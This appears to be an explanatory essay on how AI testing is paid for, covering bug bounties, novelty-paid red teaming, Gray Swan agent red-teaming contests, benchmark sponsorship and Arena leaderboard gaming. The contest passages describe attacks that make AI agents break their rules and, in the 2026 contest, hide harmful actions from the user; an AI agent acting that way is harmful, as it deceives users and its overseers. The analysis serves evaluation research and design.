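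Much of the improvement came from people who had already taken part before the change. They found a larger share of the Tier 0 and high-merit bugs than veterans had in earlier periods, which suggests that they could have found such bugs earlier but had not thought them worth the effort. The number of newcomers per month stayed about the same, but a small group of them was unusually productive. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants are hobbyists or users who stumble on a bug, and that they care little about higher rewards. Professionals go where the pay is best, so some of the productive newcomers may have come from other companies' programmes, in which case those companies lost part of what Google gained.

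The study also doesn't show how many of the bugs Google's own engineers would have found anyway. It describes human bug hunters in 2024, before AI tools were widespread. Flaws in AI models are also harder to put in a reward table than software bugs, which can usually be reproduced. A model may give a dangerous answer once in fifty tries, and the buyer has to decide whether that qualifies for a reward.

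### Paying for new kinds of failure

Higher rewards may not stop testers from all reporting the same familiar failure. *Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models*, an April 2024 policy brief by Rehse, Valet and Walter, proposes a market that pays more for failures that are new as well as harmful. An independent organiser would recruit red teamers to attack a model and separate validators to judge the results. For a medical model, both groups would include physicians. The developer would pay for the testing. A model with many failures would be expensive to test, so its developer would have a reason to fix what it could beforehand.

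Rehse, Valet and Walter (2025), in *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming*, tried the pay rule in two online experiments, with 521 people in April 2025 and 554 in July. The participants had three conversations each with a small, older chatbot and tried to make it produce harassing messages. Software scored every reply from 0 to 1 for harassment, h, and gave it a novelty score, s, based on how far its meaning was from that of the most similar earlier message. The control group saw only the harassment score and earned

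fixed payment + bonus × h.

The other group saw both scores and earned

fixed payment + bonus × h × s.

In the first experiment, s ranged from 0 to 1, so the novelty group earned at most as much as the control group for the same harassment score. In the second, s ranged from 1 to 2, so the novelty group earned at least as much. The table shows the resulting pay for two invented replies, as multiples of the bonus.

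| Reply | Control group | Novelty group, first experiment | Novelty group, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very harassing (0.8) but familiar (0.3) | 0.80 | 0.24 | 1.04 |
| Mild (0.3) but new (0.9) | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

The researchers judged success by h × s. In both experiments, the control group, which was not paid for novelty, scored higher on average than the novelty group. The novelty group's best replies were only slightly more novel than the control group's, and clearly less harassing. Many participants struggled to get any harassing reply, and the added goal of novelty made the task harder. In the first experiment, the novelty group produced more per pound of bonus, largely because the formula paid it less. In the second, it was paid more and produced less per pound.

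When the researchers compared only replies above a minimum harassment score, the novelty group's replies were more novel on average at every cut-off they tried, and at some cut-offs also scored higher on h × s. A buyer could therefore pay nothing for replies below a minimum score and reward novelty only above it. With a minimum of 0.5, the mild reply in the table would earn no bonus. The experiments did not test this rule, however. The comparison covers only replies that passed the cut-off, and participants who are paid for novelty may produce fewer of those.

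The September 2025 draft is unfinished. Several tables are missing, and the number of participants is "over 200" in the introduction but more than a thousand in the methods section. The participants came from an ordinary survey panel, and professional red teamers might be better at pursuing two goals at once.

### Two public contests

In spring 2025, the AI security company Gray Swan ran a month-long contest in which participants tried to get AI agents (models that can use tools such as email and databases) to break their own rules. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, sponsored it with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* divided the $171,800 in prizes as follows.

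| Prize | Total | How people earned it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboards | $86,000 | Breaking the most behaviours, in each round or overall |
| Share per break | $45,000 | An equal amount for each successful break |
| First breaks | $25,800 | $300 for being first to make a model fail on all of a round's targets |
| Excessive refusals | $10,000 | $500 each for the 20 people who found the most harmless requests that a model refused |
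| Newcomers | $5,000 | $100 each for the first 50 new users to succeed |

The contest counted one break per person for each forbidden thing they made a given model do. If ten people broke the same model in the same way, all ten got credit, whereas a bounty would normally have paid only the first. Duplicates are less wasteful in a contest like this because they show the sponsors how easily people find a failure.

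Each break earns less as the number of breaks grows, like the crowding effect in the entry formula. A $15,000 pool pays $5 per break if there are 3,000 breaks and $1 if there are 15,000. If a participant's winnings totaled less than $100, Gray Swan carried the money over to future contests.

AI judges ruled on each submission immediately, and participants could appeal to human experts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (July 2025) reported more than 62,000 successful attacks against 22 models, and every model failed on every behaviour it was tested on.

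Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, reported on a smaller Gray Swan contest in March 2026. This time an attack had to make an agent do something harmful and, in most scenarios, leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply to the user.

| | Contest reported in July 2025 | Contest reported in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
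| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | About 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money per success | $2.77 | $4.63 |
| Prize money per participant | About $86 | $86 |

The few dollars paid per contest success are not directly comparable to the $4,175 that Google paid for an average bug after its increase. Many of the contest successes are variations on one idea, while a Google bug is a distinct fault that engineers can repair.

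In the second contest, 0.5% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, and 8.5% against the weakest, Gemini 2.5 Pro (both since superseded). At those rates, one success takes about 200 attempts against the first model and 12 against the second. A contest that pays the same for every success therefore encourages people to focus on the weakest models.

Breaks of strong models are more informative than breaks of weak ones. Dziemian and colleagues tried a selection of the successful attacks on all the models. Those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while attacks that had beaten weak models seldom worked on strong ones. Microsoft's bonus for levels that few teams could solve is one way to pay more for harder breaks. Gray Swan's leaderboards have a similar effect, since nobody can reach the top by repeatedly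 breaking the same weak model.

### Extra accounts and hidden helpers

Contests are also vulnerable to people who enter more than once. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) describes a $20,000 research challenge in which everyone who improved the best existing result by at least 3% would get an equal share of $6,000. Suppose four people have qualified and a fifth has found an improvement of 6%. If she submits it all at once, she gets one of five shares, or $1,200. If she can submit half of it from a second account, she gets two of six shares, or $2,000. It is unclear whether this would have worked on the actual platform. Gray Swan allows only one registration per person, but enforcing such a rule depends on the organiser's checks.

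Gray Swan also banned automated tools in its 2025 contest. Such rules have become hard to enforce. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) examines contests in which teams solve hacking puzzles. One of them, RitzSec, allowed some help from AI but not puzzles solved entirely by AI, and its organisers banned about a hundred teams after the contest closed.

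Most organisers will find it difficult to be that strict. Suppose an honest team can expect $100 in prizes and a team that leaves everything to an AI can expect $500. If cheats lose their prizes when caught, cheating pays unless the organisers catch at least 80% of them. Smaller prizes would reduce the temptation but attract fewer skilled people.

The buyer may not want to ban automated tools, because real attackers can use whatever tools they like and a contest restricted to manual work may make a model look safer than it is. Some contests avoid the problem by requiring entries to be fully automated. In one competition at the hacking conference DEF CON, for example, entrants submitted AI systems that had to find and repair flaws on their own. The team that can afford the most computing has an advantage in such a contest, but the organizers can acknowledge it openly.

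### What the results measure

Rehse and colleagues argue that red teaming should measure how difficult it is to make a model misbehave, in money or skill required. Public contests come fairly close to this, and NIST, the US standards agency, calls them a unique way to assess security under pressure from attackers. But the success rate per attempt depends on who makes the attempts. A few skilled people disproportionately influenced the 2026 results, and participants could choose which models to attack. Dziemian and colleagues think the ranking of models is still meaningful, since most models faced between 130 and 160 different people and success rates showed no clear relation to that number.

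The rates are weak evidence about the risk to an actual product. Participants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that real attackers often lack, but they had only one turn to cause it. The organisers switched off the filters that some companies put around their models. They ran each attack only once per model during the contest, although an attack that works once may fail the next time.

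A contest also does not show how many failures are left. In the 2026 contest, successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts until it ended. If participants had been running out of ways to break the models, the increase would have slowed. The sponsors therefore could not conclude that their $40,000 had uncovered most of the failures.

For the X-ray model, the bigger gap is that contests concentrate on deliberate attacks, while clinics have more to fear from ordinary scans that the model misreads. If the model missed pneumonia slightly more often in patients over 80, no single scan would reveal the pattern, so nobody could submit it as a break. The firm would have to find it by testing the model on a large set of correctly labelled scans.

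### What the testers get

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reports that organisers have asked human red teamers for between 30 minutes and two weeks of their time. Some organisers also appeal to people's wish to make AI safer. Contests often pay poorly. Gray Swan's 2025 prizes came to about 10 cents per attempt, which is less than $6 an hour if an attempt took a minute on average. Because the leaderboards favoured the best performers, many people must have earned far less. Some had other reasons to take part, such as learning the trade or getting noticed. Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute offered the top ten a fast track to a job interview.

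The novelty experiments paid everyone a fixed sum plus the bonus, which averaged £6.41 an hour in total in the first experiment and £9.79 in the second. Participants spent about half an hour provoking a chatbot into being abusive. The researchers accepted only people who had said they were willing to see harmful or upsetting content. Organizers of an open contest may not know who is reading such material, or for how long.

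Paying for time as well as results would shift some of the risk back to the buyer. Google occasionally does this by giving grants to its best bug hunters. One large grant in December 2024 drew several of them away from the ordinary bounty programme, which suggests that even people who earn a lot from bounties may prefer a more certain income.

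## Paying for benchmarks and leaderboards

A benchmark can test every model on the market and reveal patterns of error that no single scan would show, whereas a bounty report describes one flaw in one model. The benchmark is therefore useful to many people, but its maker will struggle to collect money from those who use it.

Suppose a group of radiologists builds a benchmark of 3,000 chest X-rays. Three of them read each scan at $10 a reading, so the labels cost $90,000. Twelve firms sell models that it could test, and each would gain $15,000 from the results in the first year. If the benchmark keeps a fraction k of its value from one year to the next, its total worth to n firms that each gain v in the first year is

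n·v·(1 + k + k² + …) = n·v / (1 − k).

With k at 0.5, that comes to $360,000, four times the cost. But if the radiologists publish the scans and answers, the firms can copy them for free. Publication also makes the benchmark lose value faster, because a model trained on the scans can score well without diagnosing any better. If k falls to 0.2, the benchmark is worth only $225,000, and the radiologists still earn none of it. They could keep the scans secret and charge for scoring models, but then nobody else could check their labels.

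### Grants and prizes

A grant avoids the problem because the funder doesn't expect the money back. Chatbot Arena, which became the best-known leaderboard for chatbots, started on grants and donations, according to *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product*. But a grant typically pays to build a benchmark once, and the benchmark needs new questions whenever models start to do well on the old ones.

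Prizes can attract questions from people the organisers would never have thought to hire. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) describes a benchmark of 2,500 hard academic questions with short answers that software can check. Scale AI, a labelling company, reported that it and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, offered $500,000 for the best contributions. Each of the top 50 questions earned $5,000 and each of the next 500 earned $500, so half the money went to the top 50. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

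| Stage | Number | Prize pool divided by that number |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to write a question | Over 70,000 | About $7 |
| Questions that AI models failed, sent to experts | About 13,000 | $38 |
| Questions in the public benchmark | 2,500 | $200 |
| Questions that won a prize | 550 | $909 |

Nearly 1,000 people contributed, so the pool averages about $500 each. An attorney would earn that in an hour and a quarter at the top rate PYMNTS found recruiters advertising in 2026. Most contributors were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees, and for many of them co-authorship was probably worth more than the expected prize. A company that wants a private test cannot offer co-authorship and would have to pay more in cash.

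Under the entry rule, a question went forward only if several leading models failed it or, for multiple choice, did worse on average than random guessing. This makes the exam hard, but it also lets through questions whose official answer is wrong, because a model's correct answer is then marked wrong. If 5% of the questions people tried to submit had a wrong official answer and all of these passed the entry rule, they would make up 27% of the questions that reached the reviewers. The organisers therefore depended heavily on two rounds of review by people with graduate degrees in the relevant fields.

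Selecting questions this way also lowers models' initial scores. The models in the paper scored between 2.7% and 13.4%, which the paper attributes partly to the filter, and it warns against reading much into small changes near zero. It also called it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. On that forecast, half a million dollars in prizes, plus unpaid writing and review, would produce questions that stayed difficult for about a year.

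### When a developer commissions the test

A large developer can pay for a whole benchmark. The best-known case is FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems built by the research group Epoch AI. The investor Nat Friedman funded the pilot. Epoch AI then looked for a larger sponsor, and OpenAI commissioned 300 problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out what each side received.

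| | OpenAI | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership of the 300 problems | Yes | No |
| Problems and solutions outside the holdout | Full access | Full access |
| 50-problem holdout | Problems only | Problems and solutions |
| Testing other companies' models and publishing the scores | – | Free to do so |
| Sharing the questions and answers with others | – | Only with OpenAI's written permission |

Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the sponsorship and did not have it when it announced the benchmark in November 2024. It named its sponsor around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model, and explained only later who owned the problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* recounts that OpenAI advertised o3 as having solved 25.2% of the problems when the previous best was 2.0%. According to a post that The Decoder cites, the more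 than 60 mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know of OpenAI's role. Epoch AI concedes that its contract allowed it to tell them an AI company was paying, and that it should have done so systematically.

None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems, and Epoch AI said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to. But a developer can gain from a benchmark without training on it. If it has ten versions of a model and releases the one that solves the most problems, some of that version's lead will be luck. The developer can also see which branches of mathematics the test covers and buy more training data in those.

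The holdout is a partial safeguard. A model that solves 25% of such problems on average could easily score anywhere from 13% to 37% on a set of 50, so only a large advantage from seeing the answers would stand out. OpenAI also has the 50 problems, so it could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them. A sponsor that wanted its scores to be believed could agree to see nothing until testing was over. It would get less for its money, so it might want a lower price.

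### Selling practice and tests together

Developers spend far more on tasks that they can use for training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and its scores are used to adjust it to score higher. *RL Environments at Scale* (Brown, 2025) describes an environment for this as a reusable combination of tasks, rewards and a harness, the software through which the model acts. A benchmark has the same parts. *Prime Intellect launches RL environment hub* (TBPN Digest, 2025), a summary of an interview with Brown, attributes the difference to intent, since an evaluation only records the score, while training uses it to change the model.

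A developer that buys an environment and keeps it private gets a better model than its rivals, so it doesn't face the free-rider problem that discourages firms from paying for a public benchmark. In an Epoch AI newsletter, Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. The suppliers have grown quickly. Halluminate, a company of nine people, sells environments for financial work to four leading American AI companies and reports annualised revenue in the middle eight figures (Shao, 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*). Ooak, which licenses companies' internal data and builds simulated offices from it, says its annualised revenue has passed $100 million (Shao, December 2026, *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue*). These are the companies' own figures, and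 annualised revenue projects revenue from a short period over a whole year.

The cost of computing gives developers a reason to pay for good tasks. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* considers a training run in which the model makes 64 attempts at each task and writes 500,000 tokens per attempt. At $15 per million tokens, that is $480 of computing per task, so a developer that saves $50 by buying a badly designed task may waste nearly ten times as much running it. Mechanize sells training tasks, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Its calculation also values computing at the price customers would pay, which only makes sense if the developer could have sold that capacity.

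A developer could also offer a bounty for each environment that passes its checks. Contributors would work to satisfy the checks, as they did for Humanity's Last Exam. If the developer accepted any environment that current models fail, some contributors would submit tasks with a broken grader. The developer would need someone to solve a sample of the tasks and confirm that the grader accepts correct solutions.

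The same product can be used for both practice and testing, so a company that sells both has a conflict of interest. Bespoke Labs, for example, raised $40 million to build environments that train and test AI agents (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). There is no sign that Bespoke has misused its position, but any company that publishes a benchmark and also sells practice tasks can raise its customers' scores by making the two resemble each other. Outsiders would see only that the customers' models had improved.

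### A leaderboard with paying customers

Arena, the company that grew out of Chatbot Arena, found a way to make money while keeping its leaderboard free. A visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also used to rank players in games and sports. On the usual scale, if two models have scores R_A and R_B, the probability that A wins is

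1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A lead of 100 points thus means winning about 64% of the time.

Since September 2025, Arena has also sold developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with its users. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reported that the service's annualised revenue rose from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million by June 2026. Customers pay for what they use, so revenue could fall as quickly as it rose. Arena's only direct rival, Yupp, closed in March after raising $33 million. Investors still valued Arena at $1.7 billion in January, when it was called LMArena (LMArena, 2026), and at $3.1 billion in October (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

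Arena's chief executive says it competes "for the same dollar" as labelling companies such as Mercor, which suggests that developers buy its evaluations partly to improve their models. Arena also ranks these developers. It charges them for using the service, not for a good result, and blatant favouritism would ruin a business that depends on people trusting its rankings. But rules meant to be convenient for regular customers may still raise their scores, a concern critics voiced before the paid service existed.

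### The best of many tries

Developers could test unreleased models on Chatbot Arena under made-up names, and the leaderboard showed a score only for the models they released. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 16 more on the vision leaderboard. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard, and academic groups had none. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with these companies, as the paper acknowledges.

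Testing many variants and publishing the best score raises that score even if the variants are all equally good, just as a data seller can profit from submitting many meaningless variations of a dataset. For a model facing evenly matched opponents, the chance error in its score after n votes has a standard deviation of about 347/√n points. The table shows how far the best of several identical variants will score above its true level on average.

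| Variants | In standard deviations | In points, after 1,000 votes each | In points, after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

Singh and colleagues tried this with two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. In a second test, two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

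Arena replied that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer can still benefit from noise by publishing the higher score and withdrawing the lower one. The programmer Simon Willison complained that Arena's first response had skipped over this point. If companies can submit dozens of models and publish only the best score, he wrote, the leaderboard encourages them to game the system and makes it harder to tell how good they are at building useful models.

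Arena had a stronger case about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* simulates the gain from private testing but reports the results inconsistently. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, and another gives about 50 points from 20. Arena replied that these numbers depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. In its own analysis, Arena estimated a much smaller bias of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table.

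Much of the disagreement is over what counts as bias. Suppose the 27 variants differ in true quality with a standard deviation of 11 points, and chance adds noise with the same standard deviation. Observed scores would then have a standard deviation of about 15.6, and the best variant would appear 31 points better than the average one. Half of that lead would be luck and would disappear with more votes, but the rest would be a real difference in quality, at least as Arena's voters judge it. Arena argues that helping developers find their best model is good. A rival allowed only one submission would still be at a disadvantage. Arena says it never had such a limit and that any developer may test as many variants as it has capacity for, under a policy public since March 2024.

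After the criticism, Arena said that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, the released model's score would be marked as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. Those votes are free of selection bias because they arrive after the developer has chosen which model to release. But if Arena pools them with 2,000 votes from before the release, half of the bias remains, or about 8 points for the best of 27 models. Ranking the model on fresh votes alone would remove the bias.

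Singh and colleagues go further and propose publishing every score, including those of private variants. They also propose limiting simultaneous tests, for example to three per company. The best of three identical variants scores only about 9 points too high after 1,000 votes, but a company could test nine batches of three and inflate its score as much as if it had tested 27 variants at once. Publishing every score would close that loophole, although companies might then stop testing unfinished models in public.

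Private tests also provide training material. A developer that runs its model on its own computers sees every question Arena's users send to it, and testing more variants brings in more questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) together received less than a third. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters. The result still suggests that a company can make its model better at this style of question without making it much better overall.

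Charging for tests might make companies run fewer of them, but the richest could still afford the most. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, by Dave and colleagues, raises the possibility that investors would mistake the resulting scores for quality and give those companies still more money. In their small simulation of this, the effect of paid testing on market concentration changed direction depending on whether the companies' decisions came from fixed rules or language models.

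### Secret holdouts and their limits

Benchmark organisers usually guard against training on the test by keeping part of it secret. Humanity's Last Exam has both public and private questions, so its organisers can compare a model's scores on the two sets. A much higher score on the public questions suggests that the model was trained on them. This comparison works only if the two sets are equally difficult and the private set is large enough to distinguish a real difference from chance.

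A secret benchmark also becomes less secret as it is used. To test a model that runs only on its developer's computers, the evaluator has to send the questions there, so the developer may be able to record them. The developer doesn't see the answers but could pay experts to supply them. The radiologists could avoid this by running the software firm's model on their own machines, if the firm trusts them not to copy it.

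Dave and colleagues' main simulation, from October 2026, suggests another difficulty. It contains six companies that make models, an evaluator, a media outlet, a regulator, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers. A run lasts 40 rounds, each representing about a month. The companies divide their budgets between research, safety and product development, and the evaluator publishes scores. Customers choose models partly on those scores, while funders and the regulator react to events. Depending on the version, either language models or fixed rules make the decisions for the companies, funders and regulator.

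Each AI model has six abilities, such as reasoning, knowledge and safety. A benchmark score is a weighted average of them plus some noise, and the evaluator always publishes the highest score so far. Customers weigh the same abilities according to their own needs. The researchers measure

gap = published score − customer satisfaction,

counting mainly the customers whose needs are closest to what the benchmark tests. A large positive gap means that the benchmark promises more than those customers get.

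Each run ended with 13 benchmarks. When the evaluator made all of them private instead of public, the gap shrank on 10 and widened on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. With fixed rules, it shrank on nine. The gap did not shrink on every benchmark because the simulated holdouts weigh abilities slightly differently from the public tests. For example, a hypothetical model might score 80 for reasoning and only 50 for knowledge because most benchmarks reward reasoning.

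| | Medical benchmark | Logic benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Public weights | 65% knowledge, 35% reasoning | 35% knowledge, 65% reasoning |
| Public score | 60.5 | 69.5 |
| Private weights | 50% each | 50% each |
| Private score | 65 | 65 |
| Customer satisfaction | 55 | 60 |
| Gap | Widens from 5.5 to 10 | Shrinks from 9.5 to 5 |

The private medical test gives the model extra credit for reasoning, which it is good at, but doctors need it to know more medicine. When Dave and colleagues kept the weights the same and changed only the secrecy, the consistent pattern disappeared. The set of benchmarks mattered too. In the rule-based runs, the clinical and legal gaps never widened if the opening set included a test of specialist knowledge.

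Dave and colleagues describe the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses, not as a prediction of any real market. They chose the benchmark weights themselves and did not check whether any real holdout shifts credit in this way. When they measured satisfaction only among customers who care most about safety, four of the 13 results changed direction. The simulation also provides limited evidence about incentives, because in the rule-based runs more than 90% of the effect came from rescoring the same abilities with different weights, and hardly any from companies changing what they worked on. Whether secrecy discourages real developers from chasing scores remains to be tested.

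If the radiologists' public scans come from 20 hospitals and their secret ones from a single large hospital with new machines, a model could do better on the secret scans and worse in an ordinary clinic. Anyone building a holdout like this should draw both sets from the same mixture of patients and machines, and check that the mixture resembles the clinics that will use the model.

### Fresh questions by subscription

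A benchmark that people can copy is hard to sell, but nobody can copy questions that haven't been written yet. The radiologists could therefore sell a subscription. They would keep all 3,000 scans secret, replace 1,000 each year and charge firms to test their models on the current edition. At $30 a scan, the replacements would cost $30,000 a year. If the twelve firms each paid $5,000 a year, the radiologists would have $30,000 left over annually and would recover the original $90,000 in three years. They could publish the retired scans so that outsiders could check the quality of the labels.

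Arena already works somewhat like this, because visitors keep supplying new questions and votes at no charge. A medical benchmark has no such free labour, and it also has to keep its scores comparable from year to year. If an unchanged model falls from 85% to 82% on the new edition, the new scans are probably harder, and the radiologists should not count that drop against other models. They can use the 2,000 scans that stay in the test as a fixed point for comparison, as long as firms' models have not learned those scans in the meantime.

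A benchmark seller who charges by subscription benefits when questions become outdated. If the radiologists announce that half the scans have leaked, customers will need the next edition sooner, and few people can check the claim. The radiologists also depend on renewals from firms that may not like their scores. If the three firms with the worst models cancel, revenue falls to $45,000, and the clinics no longer get scores for the models they most need to be warned about.

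## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

In most outside evaluation of AI, the company being evaluated chooses and pays the evaluator. Under this developer-pays arrangement, an evaluator hired to test one model can lose the whole job over a poor score, whereas radiologists who sell a benchmark by subscription lose only some income when a low-scoring firm cancels. Developer-pays evaluation is still better than having no outside evaluator. In a keynote reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, objected that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

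Suppose the software firm pays a testing company $30,000 a year to evaluate its diagnostic model, and $10,000 of that is profit. If the reports are favourable, the firm renews the contract 90% of the time, so each renewal is worth $10,000 / (1 − 0.9) = $100,000 in present and future profit. If an unfavourable report cuts the chance of renewal to 50%, writing one costs the testing company

(0.9 − 0.5) × $100,000 = $40,000,

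which is more than the entire fee.

The risk of being caught discourages false reports. If somebody re-checks one report in five and always recognises a false one, lying to gain the $40,000 loses money on average only if being caught would cost the evaluator more than $200,000. A large testing company with a reputation to protect may have that much to lose. A freelancer probably doesn't, unless she has put down a deposit that she forfeits for a false report. If nobody re-checks reports, only the evaluator's conscience discourages lying.

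The evaluator may be able to produce a favorable result without lying, by testing the model mostly on scans from familiar machines, ending the search for failures early, or calling a serious failure an unusual case.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this conflict comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there that could pollute heavily have had to submit an audit every year. Each factory hired its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times and measure pollutants in the air and waste water. The state certified the auditors and could strike off any who filed false reports, and no audit firm could serve the same factory for more than three years running. But hardly anyone checked the reports. Factories paid an average of about $480 for an audit, although a proper one cost about $800 at a typical textile factory, so some auditors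 were probably not taking all the measurements.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to new rules for two years. The researchers chose each of these factories' auditors at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of $900. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors got $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, which kept the average at $900.

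Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some factories under the old rules, whose auditors did not expect it.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | 5% |
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Re-check readings for airborne particles in the same range | 19% | 14% |

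Under the old rules, auditors reported only 7% of factories exceeding the limit for airborne particles, while the re-checks found 59% did. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more violations at the factories where the new rules applied, so the new rules attracting more honest people does not fully explain the difference.

Factories under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (28%) lower, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network that took part. Nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. This is probably because honest reports changed what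 factories did only where the regulator acted on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the reforms depend on one another. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no re-checks can keep the extra money without doing better work. If the factory still chooses the auditor, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with re-checks. Assigning auditors at random does little good if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work. The pollution levels that auditors reported jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is some separate evidence for the bonus, but the researchers did not randomise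 its timing.

The trial also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors and re-checkers might eventually collude. They tentatively estimate the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per factory and the benefits at $7,300. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software so that neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits whom. Factories now pay a fixed price, and J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that the new guidelines require someone to double-check the auditors' work.

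Red teaming is harder to re-check than a waste-water measurement or a benchmark result, because two honest teams may find different flaws. If each team has an independent 60% chance of finding a particular flaw, there is a 24% chance that the first team misses it and the second finds it. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman that could avoid this problem, which is to change something secretly and see whether the inspector reports it. A regulator could do this by giving evaluators a test copy of the diagnostic model with a known weakness.

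### Shopping for ratings

Credit-rating agencies are much larger than Gujarat's auditors and have well-known reputations to protect, yet they seem to have a similar problem. Companies that issue bonds usually pay an agency to rate how likely they are to repay. In a study cited by Duflo and colleagues, Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the team that monitored existing ratings of complex debt judged it more accurately than the team that dealt with new business. Neither study was an experiment, so other differences between the agencies or the teams may partly explain the results.

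Companies can also get inflated ratings from honest agencies by shopping around. Suppose three agencies rate the same bond, and their independent errors have a standard deviation of one grade. If the borrower asks all three for a preliminary opinion and hires the most favourable, the published rating will be about 0.85 of a grade too high on average. Private testing biased developers' scores on Arena's leaderboard in the same way. In 2008, New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree to charge for ratings upfront. An agency can then earn something even if the borrower dislikes its opinion, but the borrower can still go elsewhere next time.

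An AI developer could commission three evaluations of a new model and publish only the most favorable. Requiring it to register each evaluation before the work starts, and to publish them all, would make this much harder. If someone else picks the evaluator at random, the developer cannot choose one it expects to be lenient.

### Other people who could pay

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | What can go wrong |
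|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-pays | The developer | The developer | Evaluators gain by being lenient |
| Buyer-pays | The model's customers | The customers | Each customer waits for another to pay |
| Industry levy with random assignment | All developers, in proportion to sales | A lottery among qualified evaluators | The industry influences who qualifies |
| Insurer-pays | The insurer, out of premiums | The insurer | Nobody counts harm that leads to no claim |
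| Public procurement | Taxpayers | A government agency | Small budgets, cheap bids, political pressure |
| Licensed private regulators | The developer | The developer, from a licensed list | Regulators gain by being lenient unless the government checks them |

Customers want to know how well a product works before they buy it, but each would rather have another customer pay for the test. If a reliable test of the diagnostic model costs $30,000, a buying group of 200 clinics could charge each member $150, though clinics that didn't join might still learn the result. The group would also need the software firm's cooperation to test the model thoroughly. A large hospital chain could demand that cooperation as a condition of sale, but a single clinic could not.

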